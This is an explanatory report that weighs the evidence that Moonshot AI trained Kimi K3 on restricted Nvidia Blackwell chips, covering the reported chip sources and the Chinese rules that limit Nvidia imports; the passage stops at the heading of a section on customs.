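# Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 and China's own restrictions on importing Nvidia chips

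## The July 2026 report and the background to it

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company that develops the Kimi family of AI models. On 29 July 2026 the technology site Tom's Hardware reported that Moonshot had trained its newest model, Kimi K3, with the help of Blackwell chips, AI processors from the US company Nvidia. The United States bars the sale of Blackwell chips to Chinese firms, and China, for its own reasons, restricts their import. According to the headline of the article, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, the company had "circumvented both U.S. export and Chinese import controls" to get its computing power.

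Tom's Hardware relied on two sources for its account of the hardware. One was a paywalled exclusive in The Information, a US technology news site. Three people "with knowledge of the matter" had told The Information that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwell chips, and two of them said the company wanted more for its next model, Kimi K4. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the exclusive, Moonshot had used two Chinese firms with Blackwell chips in their data centres. Neither had enough, so Moonshot's engineers had to work out how to join eight-chip servers into one system across more than one data centre. Semafor, which also summarised the exclusive, wrote that the capacity was combined from multiple cloud providers.

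The other source was a 22 July post on X by Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He wrote that Moonshot had "acquired" servers fitted with GB300s, which are Blackwell chips, and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely" for training its models. Kratsios published no evidence, as The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* pointed out, and neither Nvidia nor Moonshot answered that outlet's request for comment. He also accused Moonshot of distillation, meaning that it trained K3 on the outputs of a US model. China's Commerce Ministry denied this in a statement translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Chinese embassy in Washington called his comments "entirely unfounded", according to *US accuses Chinas Moonshot of stealing from Anthropics Fable*, a Reuters story in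 The Standard, but the embassy's spokesperson discussed intellectual property and did not address the chips.

The public case consists of claims by unnamed people and an official who showed no documents. The Information presented its three sources as confirming part of what Kratsios had written, which adds some support, but an outsider can't tell whether the two accounts come from the same original source. A spokesperson for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export rules, also told The Information that the agency was formally investigating whether Chinese firms such as Moonshot were gaining access to advanced US chips. This shows that Washington had a suspicion and was pursuing it, not that it had found a violation.

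### Moonshot AI and Kimi K3

Moonshot was founded in March 2023, according to its website, as cited in Pandaily's *Moonshot AI Denies Entering the US Market*. Yang Zhilin is its founder and chief executive. Its investors include most of the large Chinese internet companies, among them Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan, as well as the venture firm HSG, formerly Sequoia China. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reported that a $2 billion funding round in May 2026 had valued the company at over $20 billion. By late July it was trying to close another round at a valuation of up to $50 billion, and it plans to list its shares in Hong Kong early in 2027.

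Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, the company promised to publish all of them by 27 July, and it did so that week. This makes K3 an "open-weight" model, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run without going through Moonshot. No earlier open model was as large. The next largest that Gordon mentions, DeepSeek V4, has 1.6 trillion parameters.

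K3 caused a stir because of its performance as well as its size. At launch it scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests run by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, against 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The best open rival, GLM-5.2, scored 51. K3 also immediately ranked first on a leaderboard where developers compare two models' attempts at the same web page. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports both results. Moonshot AI conceded that K3 trailed the two US leaders overall. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model this strong before early 2027, according to Gordon, and technology shares fell sharply after the release.

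K3 is no longer Moonshot's best model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the company built by training K3 further, came out in October 2026 and placed fourth on the same index with 55 points. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives K3 44 points on the October index, compared with 57 in July. Artificial Analysis has presumably made the index harder, so the July and October scores should not be compared.

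At first many observers saw K3 as an example of doing more with less compute, or processing power. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, had said at the World Economic Forum earlier in the year, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute." The company claimed that changes to K3's design made it about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2, at turning compute into ability. Bank of America analysts quoted by Tom's Hardware concluded that Chinese developers could still make large jumps despite their shortage of compute. All of this could still be true if Moonshot had Blackwell chips, but efficiency would then explain less of K3's ability, and there would be the question of where the chips came from.

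Moonshot did run short of computing capacity. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) reported that the company stopped taking new subscriptions within days of the launch because users had overwhelmed its capacity.

### Chips, servers and racks

That shortage concerned inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. In training, the earlier stage, a developer builds the model by passing vast amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters after each batch. The two stages put different demands on hardware. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working on one job for weeks or months. The chips must keep exchanging results, so slow connections leave expensive processors idle. An operator can split inference across many separate installations, each with its own copy of the model. For a model that writes text a piece at a time,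 how fast a chip reads its memory often matters more in inference than how fast it calculates.

Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100, H200 and H20, preceded its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300. Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened Hopper chip, for China to satisfy US export rules. The table gives approximate computing power, in trillions of 16-bit operations per second, for the four chips most relevant to this case, based on Nvidia's specifications.

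| Chip | Generation | Computing power | Memory | US rules | Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper | 148 | 96 GB | Sale to China needs a licence | No published ban; officials have discouraged purchases |
| H200 | Hopper | 989 | 141 GB | Approved Chinese firms may buy it | Admitted only in limited numbers |
| B300 | Blackwell | about 2,250 | up to 288 GB | No sale to Chinese firms | Import blocked, according to Tom's Hardware |
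| GB300 (per Blackwell chip) | Blackwell | about 2,500 | up to 288 GB | No sale to Chinese firms | Import blocked, according to Tom's Hardware |

A B300 does arithmetic roughly fifteen times as fast as an H20. The H20 is much less limited in memory speed, reading about 4 terabytes a second, compared with 4.8 for the H200. A Chinese developer might therefore train on one kind of chip and serve its customers on another. Tom's Hardware reported that Moonshot divided its work this way, using H20s for inference.

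The way chips are connected matters as much as the chips themselves. They are usually grouped in servers of eight, with Nvidia's fast NVLink connections within each server and a slower network between servers. Moonshot trained K2 on servers with eight H800s each, an earlier Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, according to InfoQ (2025). The GB300, by contrast, is a module that pairs Blackwell chips with an Nvidia central processor, and Nvidia builds it into a rack in which 72 Blackwell chips share the fast connections.

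K3 is the kind of model that gains from the larger unit. Its parameters include 896 groups, called experts, and the model uses 16 of them for each piece of text it handles, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at any moment. This "mixture-of-experts" design reduces computation but adds traffic between chips, because the experts in use may be on different chips. Reuters' *New Nvidia Server Speeds Up Chinese AI Models 10-Fold* (2025) reports that Nvidia's 72-chip server ran recent models of this type ten times faster, based on Nvidia's own measurements of inference.

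Memory is another constraint. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the technical summary published with the weights, states that the company stores them in a four-bit format. At half a byte each, 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes. A server with eight B300s has about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the model, but one with eight H200s has only 1.1. Tom's Hardware reported that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running the model on H20s. Training needs far more memory, since the chips must also hold the pending adjustments to every parameter.

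The Information's sources reportedly described work on eight-chip Blackwell servers linked across data centres. This looks like the approach of a developer that cannot get enough chips in one place. Kratsios's post also refers to Blackwell chips, but possibly in different machines. He named the GB300, the chip used in the 72-chip rack, whereas an eight-chip Blackwell server would normally contain B200s or B300s. Moonshot may have used both.

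### Blocked from both sides

Export controls limit what a country's sellers may send abroad and to whom, while import controls limit what may enter a country. The United States uses export controls on AI chips to hold back Chinese AI, chiefly on grounds of national security. Beijing keeps out some of the same chips for industrial reasons. It wants Chinese firms to buy Chinese processors so that the companies making them have customers and improve.

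US export controls and China's import restrictions work independently. A US licence to sell a chip to a Chinese buyer does not oblige China to let it in. The clearest example is the H200, which Washington has allowed approved Chinese firms to buy but Beijing has admitted only in limited numbers. Likewise, Chinese permission to import Blackwell chips would not make it legal under US rules to supply them.

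The US and Chinese restrictions also differ in scope. US rules on Blackwell chips depend on who the buyer is as well as where the goods are going. The Next Web mentions a May 2026 memo that reaffirmed the ban on sales to Chinese companies, at a time when officials were examining shipments to those companies' subsidiaries abroad. An import control applies only to goods that enter the country. If Moonshot used chips in Thailand through remote access, no hardware crossed the Chinese border.

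The US and Chinese restrictions also differ in form. The US publishes its export regulations, while much of the Chinese restriction is administrative guidance, meaning instructions that officials give to firms, often orally and without publishing them, and expect firms to follow. The US has required a licence for the H20 since April 2025, and Chinese officials have urged companies not to buy it, though this pressure does not appear in statute. Tom's Hardware's description of the H20 as a chip that neither side's trade law blocks is therefore too simple.

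### Three claims in one headline

The claim that Moonshot got around Chinese import controls to train K3 depends on three separate claims: that Moonshot trained K3 on Blackwell chips, that those chips were in China, and that Moonshot evaded a Chinese rule to use them.

The use of Blackwell chips has the best support, from three unnamed people and from Kratsios, who qualified his claim with "likely". Moonshot's summary of K3 does not name the training hardware, though it says the company ran some of its tests on H20s. Engineers can prepare a model for K3's four-bit format on either Blackwell chips, which calculate in such formats directly, or Hopper chips, which do not, so the format does not show which were used. Moonshot says it chose the format for "broad hardware compatibility". Bloomberg reported that Alibaba had supplied a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips for K3, which sources identified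 as H200s, a Hopper chip. Alibaba denied the chip type but not the deal, according to The Next Web. The evidence supports at most the claim that K3 was trained partly on Blackwell chips, and how much of the training ran on them is unknown.

It is less clear that the chips were in China. Tom's Hardware wrote that two Chinese firms had Blackwell chips in their data centres despite the restrictions on both sides. This implies that the chips were in China, but the article named no site. Kratsios said some of the chips were in Thailand. He did not say where the servers that Moonshot had "acquired" were, but Reuters understood him to mean that they were the ones in Thailand. According to documents that surfaced in November, Moonshot rented Blackwell servers in a Chinese city. But Stan (2026) reported in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* that the parties signed the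 rental contract in August, after K3 was released, and that Moonshot disputes the documents.

Tom's Hardware gave no source for its claim that Moonshot evaded a Chinese rule. It named no regulation, agency or official, and referred only to "Chinese policies" that block the import of Blackwell chips. Kratsios complained of breaches of US rules, and The Information also cited US rules when it explained why Moonshot should not have had the chips. The headline's claim about Chinese rules looks like an inference that somebody must have evaded the import block because the chips were there. That may be true, but it need not have been Moonshot, which on this account was using other companies' machines and may have imported nothing. Tom's Hardware also called it an open secret that leading Chinese firms own or can reach such chips, and noted a theory that the authorities deliberately ignore this so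 that developers like Moonshot can catch up with their US rivals, in which case "circumvented" is the wrong word for what happened on the Chinese side.

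## How Moonshot is said to have obtained Nvidia chips

Reporters and US officials have described six places where Moonshot obtained or sought Nvidia chips. Only three could have contributed to K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026: Blackwell servers belonging to two Chinese firms, a large cluster supplied by Alibaba, and GB300s that Moonshot is said to have bought or to have used in Thailand. The other three, which came to light in November, are a lease in the Chinese city of Qingyang, talks with European data centres and an abandoned deal in Indonesia. The lease is the earliest of these, but it was signed in August, after K3 was finished, so it can't confirm claims about the chips used for K3, though it may make them easier to believe.

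### Two Chinese firms with Blackwell servers

The most direct account of Blackwell chips in K3's training comes from the three people who spoke to The Information. The suppliers, two Chinese firms according to Tom's Hardware's summary, remain unnamed. The article presents the chips as having got past Beijing's import block as well as the US ban, which suggests that the suppliers' data centres are in mainland China. But large Chinese technology firms also run data centres abroad, and Blackwell chips in a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia, for example, would never have crossed the Chinese border.

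Nobody has reported a denial. That counts for little, since firms without public names have nothing to deny.

The timing fits because the sources were describing K3's own training, but they did not say how much Moonshot relied on Blackwells. Their statement that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips "including" Blackwells would be true whether the Blackwells did nearly all the work or only the end of it. Developers usually begin with pretraining, a long run over a large amount of text, and follow it with a shorter period of post-training, in which the model practises tasks and gets feedback. A company with a few fast chips might reserve them for either stage. Tom's Hardware's summary suggests the Blackwells had a large role, since Moonshot's engineers reportedly joined servers in different data centres, which is a lot of work for a minor job.

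Two people also told The Information that K4 would be significantly larger than K3. If they were right, Moonshot had a reason to keep looking for chips after July.

### The Alibaba cluster

Alibaba is the only company these reports name as a supplier of chips for K3. The 20,000 Nvidia chips in Bloomberg's report make up a substantial part of Moonshot's total computing power, according to The Next Web's summary. The deal is commercially unsurprising because Alibaba is one of Moonshot's largest investors and expects the companies it backs to use its cloud. Indirect support for the deal comes from Bloomberg's report that some people inside Alibaba were disappointed that a rival team with access to similar resources had produced a better model than Alibaba's own Qwen.

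Bloomberg's sources said the chips were H200s. Alibaba denied this but declined to say what it had supplied instead. Its denial would still be true if it had supplied a cluster of H20s or the older H800s, which are also Hopper chips.

The type of chip largely determines whether this cluster could have trained K3 by itself. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. K3 has 104 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, about twice as many as it used for K2, pretraining would take roughly 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 20,000 H200s running at 35 percent of their rated speed would finish in about a month, while the same number of H20s would need about seven months.

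The token count and the 35 percent are both guesses, and the estimate excludes post-training and the experiments that come before a large run. Still, it suggests that with 20,000 H200s to itself, Moonshot would have had little need to combine Blackwell servers from two other suppliers. The search for Blackwells makes much more sense if Alibaba's chips were H20s, or if Moonshot needed many of them to serve its users.

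The cluster's location is unclear. The Next Web notes that Chinese cloud companies have sometimes gained access to restricted chips owned by foreign firms overseas and leased the capacity to customers in China. If Alibaba did that here, the chips did not enter China. If the chips were H200s on the mainland, they were either among the limited number Beijing has allowed in or imported without its permission.

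Nothing in either account indicates that Alibaba is one of the two firms that The Information's sources described. The Next Web treats the cluster as Hopper chips, separate from whatever access Moonshot had to Blackwells.

### The White House accusation

Kratsios posted about GB300 servers and Thailand six days after K3's release. In the passage that The Next Web quotes, he gave the purpose as "likely to train its AI models". He did not mention K3 there, or give a date, a number of chips, a seller or the operator of a data centre. Nvidia's customers began to receive GB300 systems in the second half of 2025, so Moonshot could have used some for K3, but the accusation does not establish that it did.

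Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, and Reuters both took the charge to be that Moonshot had obtained restricted chips abroad. If that reading is correct, Kratsios was describing chips that stayed outside China, and his post does not support the claim that Moonshot got around Chinese import controls.

One piece of outside support comes from a person familiar with Moonshot, who confirmed that the company had a channel to Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia, according to The Next Web's article on the Alibaba cluster. This person seems to have been close to the company and not to the US government, so the two accounts are less likely to share a source. But the person did not specify whether Moonshot was renting or buying the chips, which matters under US rules. The confirmation therefore supports the claim about access in Thailand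 better than the claim about purchased servers.

Most of the public argument was about Kratsios's other charge, distillation. He alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform to extract the abilities of US models on a large scale and had switched between methods of access to avoid detection. Chow noted that Kratsios presented no evidence that outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had been used to build K3, and AI researchers disagreed about whether the two models' release dates made this possible. Anthropic had already complained about Moonshot in February, when it said it had linked more than 3.4 million interactions with its Claude models to the company, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026).

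Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent followed Kratsios by warning that Chinese firms could be sanctioned or added to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. An administration official told The Information that discussions about listing Moonshot were preliminary.

### The replies from Moonshot and Beijing

Moonshot told the National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, that K3's performance gains came from original changes to its underlying architecture, according to AsiaOne. This responds to the charge of distillation but has no bearing on whether Moonshot used Blackwells, because a developer can improve a model's architecture and also train the model on those chips.

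The Chinese government also answered only half of the accusation. Its fullest reply, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), dated 27 July, responds to a question about distillation and the threat of sanctions and does not discuss chips. The spokesperson said that the US charges lacked "any actual evidence" and ignored how soon Chinese models had appeared after American ones, and that many US companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. The ministry threatened to take all necessary measures against any action that substantially harmed Chinese interests.

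The spokesperson also praised Chinese AI firms for giving equal weight to technological self-reliance and open cooperation, but did not mention Nvidia, Thailand or chips. This silence should not be treated as an admission. The ministry may have known nothing about Moonshot's hardware, and any answer would have been awkward. A denial would have meant vouching for a private company's suppliers, while defending the purchases would have contradicted officials who tell firms to buy Chinese.

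The Chinese embassy rejected Kratsios's comments as a whole but did not address the chips either. By the end of July, neither Moonshot nor Beijing had specifically denied the claim that the company used Blackwells.

### Hardware in Moonshot's own publications

Moonshot's engineers had been open about the hardware for K2, down to the two terabytes of ordinary memory in each server, which InfoQ reported.

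Moonshot AI's launch post for K3 named two Nvidia chips, the L20 and the H200, but neither as training hardware. The company used the L20, a less powerful chip for the Chinese market, to measure a piece of software that K3 had written. It used the H200 and a processor from an unnamed "alternative vendor" to test how well K3 and several rival models could speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a chip. Some of the kernels belonged to K3's own design, and an early version of K3 handled most of the team's kernel work late in development. The engineers evidently cared how such operations ran on an H200, but a kernel test needs only a server or so and is poor evidence of a cluster of thousands of chips.

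In the August version of its post, Moonshot AI replaced "NVIDIA H200" with "NVIDIA Hopper GPUs", which removed the post's only mention of the H200. The company gave no reason. The change may have been routine editing, since the August version also has other corrections and fuller notes on the tests. Or Moonshot may have preferred not to name a chip that Beijing admits only in limited numbers and that Alibaba denied supplying.

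The fuller notes show that Moonshot had H20s. It ran one benchmark on H20s where the official version uses H100s, and it used a version of another that had been recalibrated for the H20. This gives some support to the Tom's Hardware report that Moonshot uses H20s for inference, although running benchmarks is a much smaller job than serving customers. In the launch post, Moonshot recommended running K3 on 64 or more "accelerators" in a "supernode", meaning a large group of processors with fast connections between them. This advice was not specific to the H20, and other vendors sell such systems too, so it does not show what Moonshot itself owns or rents.

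Moonshot published a full technical report on K3 with the weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Neither Tom's Hardware nor The Next Web cites that report or Moonshot's listing documents on the training hardware, and it is unclear whether these sources identify the hardware. Companies that list in Hong Kong, as Moonshot plans to do, must tell investors about their suppliers and main legal risks, so a prospectus could confirm or refute some of the claims the press has attributed to unnamed people.

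### The Qingyang lease

Only one reported source of Moonshot's chips is supported by documents, and it is the one Moonshot has disputed in most detail. On 10 November 2026 Bloomberg reported on financing documents for a group of Nvidia servers in Qingyang, a city in western China that the government has made one of its national computing hubs. According to Stan's summary of the documents, Moonshot signed a deal in August to pay 432 million yuan to rent 32 servers made by the US company Super Micro and fitted with B300 chips. At the usual eight chips per server, that makes 256 Blackwell chips.

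The servers belong to Lingmeixin, a Beijing firm that presents itself online as a seller of DJI drones. It financed the purchase with a loan of 200 million yuan, about $30 million, from Beijing Zhongguancun Bank. It offered as security the servers and its contract with Moonshot, under which the rent would come to more than twice the loan.

Lingmeixin's supplier was chiefly a liquor merchant, with Maotai, a Chinese spirit, among its wares, and had only lately branched out into AI. The documents do not show how that company obtained the servers, and Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had a US export licence for them.

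After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Stan does not identify who altered them. Whoever did may have wanted to hide a customer or correct an entry that wrongly named Moonshot. The change shows that someone with control over the records reacted to the reporters' questions, and later readers cannot use those records to check what Bloomberg saw.

Moonshot said the documents were inaccurate, that it had no business relationship with Lingmeixin, and that it had neither taken part in the financing nor approved it. Its denial about the financing could be true even if the lease was real, since an owner might pledge a rental contract to a bank without involving the tenant. Its denial of a business relationship is harder to reconcile with the documents. If that denial is true, either Lingmeixin had no contract with Moonshot, or Moonshot dealt with an intermediary.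 A borrower seeking a large loan would have had a motive to claim a famous tenant, though a bank lending 200 million yuan would also have had a motive to check whether the lease was real.

Nvidia said the firms involved were not its customers and did not receive its support. Super Micro said it did no business with them and followed all US export rules. Both statements are compatible with the servers being in Qingyang, because machines can change hands several times after the manufacturer sells them. In Stan's account, neither company said the servers were fake or somewhere else.

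Under the assumptions used above for the Alibaba cluster, pretraining K3 in three months would take about 3,000 Blackwells, nearly twelve times the 256 chips in the Qingyang servers. The servers would have been more useful for running K3, since each could hold the whole model and Moonshot had been short of capacity for its users. They might also have helped with K3.1 Pro, released in October, if they were working by then. The documents, as reported, do not establish what the servers were for.

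The lease matters more for the question of where the chips are. The July reports only implied that there were Blackwell chips in Chinese data centres. The Qingyang documents name a city, an owner, a lender and a server model, so they are much better evidence that such chips reach the mainland and that Chinese firms deal in them. Whether Moonshot was the customer is disputed.

### Plans in Europe and Indonesia

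Moonshot was also looking for chips outside China in the autumn. A Tom's Hardware article of 5 November, *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, cites a CNBC report that the company was in talks with at least one European data centre. According to the report, Moonshot wanted to lease clusters of 8,000 or more chips, mainly for inference, and was also interested in capacity for training. One such cluster would have more than thirty times as many chips as the Qingyang lease.

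Under the plan, Moonshot would use the chips remotely while the hardware stayed in Europe. Hess (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that US law did not then restrict cloud providers from selling computing power to Chinese companies. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Moonshot was in talks, and neither article reports a signed contract.

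The Indonesian plan had got further. Two sources told the US news site The Information that Moonshot had a $150 million deal to access Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia (*China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*). Moonshot dropped the deal in November, the same week Washington announced a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The rule presumably threatens the European talks as well.

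The end of the Indonesian deal is limited evidence of how Moonshot behaves. The company or its partner withdrew within days of the US publishing a rule that covered what Moonshot was doing. If the Qingyang documents are accurate, Moonshot was at the same time renting Blackwells inside China, where US officials have less power to enforce US rules and most of the restrictions that applied were Beijing's.

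### Strength of the evidence

The table shows how strong the public evidence is for each source of chips. A "strong" grade would require an admission by one of the parties or an undisputed document, and none of the six sources has either. "Moderate" means several people back the claim, or one person does and there is some independent support for it. "Weak" means the claim depends on a single unsupported statement or on inference.

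| Reported source | Location | Who reports it | Denials | Could it have served K3? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell servers of two unnamed Chinese firms | Mainland China implied, no site named | Three unnamed people for K3's use of Blackwells, in The Information; details from Tom's Hardware | None reported | Yes | Moderate for the use of Blackwells, weak for their location |
| 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba | Unclear | Several unnamed people, in Bloomberg | Alibaba denies that they were H200s, but not the deal | Yes | Moderate for the deal, weaker for the chip type |
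| GB300 servers bought, and GB300s used in Thailand | Thailand for the chips used; not stated for the servers | Kratsios; a person familiar with Moonshot confirms a Southeast Asian channel | Chinese embassy rejects his comments in general terms | Possibly; no dates given | Moderate for access in Southeast Asia, weak for the purchase |
| 32 B300 servers leased from Lingmeixin | Qingyang, China | Financing documents seen by Bloomberg | Moonshot disputes the documents; Nvidia and Super Micro deny dealing with the firms | No, signed in August | Moderate for the servers, disputed for Moonshot's part |
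| Clusters of 8,000 or more chips from European providers | Europe | CNBC, in Tom's Hardware | None reported | No, talks reported in November | Moderate for the talks; no contract reported |
| $150 million deal for Blackwell access | Indonesia | Two sources, in The Information | None reported | No sign that it did; dropped in November | Moderate |

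## The rules and agencies through which China limits Nvidia imports

Whether Moonshot or its suppliers got around Chinese import controls depends on what those controls are. Chinese officials use at least six instruments to limit imports of Nvidia's chips, and no single rule is known to keep the chips out. Only some of these instruments are import rules in the strict sense. Officials use the others to tell firms what to buy or to put pressure on Nvidia itself.

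| Instrument | Issuer | Whom it binds | Published? | If a firm ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions not to buy | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and other agencies | Technology firms that officials contact | No | No stated penalty, but trouble with a powerful regulator |
| Case-by-case permission to import | National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), by one account | Firms that want H200s | No | The chips may not clear customs |
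| Customs clearance | General Administration of Customs | Importers and their agents | The general rules are; the orders on Nvidia chips are not | Goods stay out; penalties if the law bans or restricts them |
| Domestic chips in state-funded data centres | Unknown | Developers of projects with state money | No | Removal of the chips or suspension of the project |
| Security inquiry | CAC | Nvidia | The summons is | Unclear; the CAC announced no penalty |
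| Antitrust inquiry | State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) | Nvidia | Yes, briefly | A fine |

### Published trade law

China has a published system for restricting imports. Its current Foreign Trade Law, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国对外贸易法* (2025), took effect on 1 March 2026. It lets goods enter freely unless another law or regulation says otherwise. The government can ban or restrict a product on any of a dozen grounds, including protecting national security and establishing a particular domestic industry or speeding up its growth. A ban on Nvidia's chips would fit either of those two grounds, so the government has the legal power to impose one.

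The law requires the commerce ministry, working with other departments, to publish catalogues of the goods they ban or restrict. Restricted goods need a quota or a licence. With approval from the State Council, China's cabinet, the ministry can also temporarily ban or restrict specific goods that are not in the catalogues. The law does not expressly require it to publish those temporary decisions. Customs can penalise anyone who imports banned goods, or restricted goods without permission, and serious cases can lead to prosecution. The authorities may then refuse the offender's licence applications for up to three years. An importer who objects to an official decision can ask for a review or sue.

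An older version of the Foreign Trade Law, which applied during 2025, also provided for catalogues and temporary bans. The new version adds the protection of China's sovereignty, security and development interests to the law's stated aims (Wei, 2025, *Foreign Trade Law (Revision)*).

Nobody has shown that Beijing used this system against Nvidia. *Ask Huawei First, Close the Gate Later* (2026), a blog post, describes a search of Chinese policy databases and ministry announcements from December 2024 to August 2026 that found no document banning Nvidia by name. A blogger's search is weak evidence, and a search for the company's name could miss a relevant entry because trade catalogues usually identify goods by tariff code, not maker. But Global Trade Alert, a specialist monitor of trade measures, has also failed to find a legal basis. Its *China ban on the purchase of Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D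 chips* (2025) lists the main Chinese measures against foreign chips from August 2025 to May 2026 and attaches the word "reportedly" to each. Its entry *Government reportedly bans the purchase of Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D chips* (2025) gives only "Instrument unclear" in place of a category from the international classification of non-tariff measures.

### From the H20 summons to the end of 2025

China's first official move against Nvidia was an antitrust investigation, which did not stop anyone from buying the company's chips. SAMR, the market regulator, announced it on 9 December 2024, according to Global Times' *China’s top market regulator launches probe into Nvidia* (2024). SAMR suspected that Nvidia had breached the Anti-Monopoly Law and the conditions the regulator set in 2020 when it approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment.

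Pressure on buyers began in the summer of 2025, after Washington reversed its effective ban on H20 sales. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the CAC's public notice, which cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The state news agency Xinhua reported the summons the same day in China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), and the Associated Press followed with *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025).

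The CAC's stated evidence was indirect. US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American experts had reportedly said that the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely was mature. Neither point shows that the H20 had such features, and Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors. Still, the summons gave officials a public reason to discourage purchases.

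Officials also gave instructions to Nvidia's customers, and three news organisations published accounts in August that differ on how strong those instructions were. In the mildest, a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle's *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20 AI Chip Purchases*, the CAC and other agencies called in Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and some smaller firms and asked why they needed Nvidia's chips when they could buy from Chinese suppliers. Bloomberg reported on 12 August, in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), that authorities had sent firms notices discouraging use of the H20. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies.

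Harici's *China warns tech giants like Tencent and ByteDance* summarises the most severe account, from The Information, in which the CAC met with more than a dozen companies and told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to stop buying Nvidia chips completely. Trivium China's *Beijing pressures firms over Nvidia’s H20 chip* (2025) also describes an instruction to more than a dozen firms, but limits it to the H20. All of these accounts could be accurate if officials gave different companies different messages or became stricter over a few weeks. The summaries do not name Moonshot, so it is unclear whether it received any instruction, though its investors Alibaba and Tencent did.

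SAMR announced on 15 September that its preliminary investigation had found violations by Nvidia and that it would investigate further, according to Xinhua's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025). The same week, the CAC told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and to cancel their orders. Nvidia had designed this workstation chip to stay within US limits on sales to China, and several companies had indicated that they would buy tens of thousands. The Financial Times reported the CAC's instruction on 17 September, and Bloomberg confirmed it through its own sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025).

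The Financial Times first described an order to stop buying "all" of Nvidia's AI chips, then removed the word "all". Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) records the correction. The corrected report is evidence only of an order covering one product. An order covering all Nvidia AI chips would have included the Blackwell servers that Moonshot is said to have used.

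Official announcements confirm the dates of the summons and of both steps in the antitrust case. The instructions to buyers are known only from press reports citing unnamed people, which date the H20 guidance to late July and the first half of August and the RTX Pro 6000D order to the week of 15 September. Reuters reported the rule on state-funded data centres on 5 November. In December, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, but Beijing did not respond in full until 2026.

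### Chips in state-funded data centres

The November rule, as reported, limits which chips developers may install but does not restrict imports. Two people told Reuters that the government had issued guidance requiring new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. According to the Reuters story, published by Free Malaysia Today as *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), regulators had ordered projects less than 30 percent complete to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and would decide on more advanced projects case by case.

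The November guidance went further than a requirement reported in August, which told data centre operators to buy at least half their chips from Chinese makers, according to PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia*. It also led a private developer in a north-western province to put a project on hold, according to one of Reuters' sources. The developer had received state money and had planned to use Nvidia chips.

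Reuters' sources did not identify the agency behind the guidance and did not know whether it applied nationwide or only in certain provinces. It could affect many data centres, since most in China have had some state help with construction, and Reuters counted over $100 billion in state funding for AI data centre projects since 2021. But the guidance, as described, does not cover data centres that were built entirely with private money or were already finished, so a Blackwell server in one of those would not break it. Whether it covers the servers said to be in Qingyang depends on who paid for the building and when construction began.

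### Customs and permission to import

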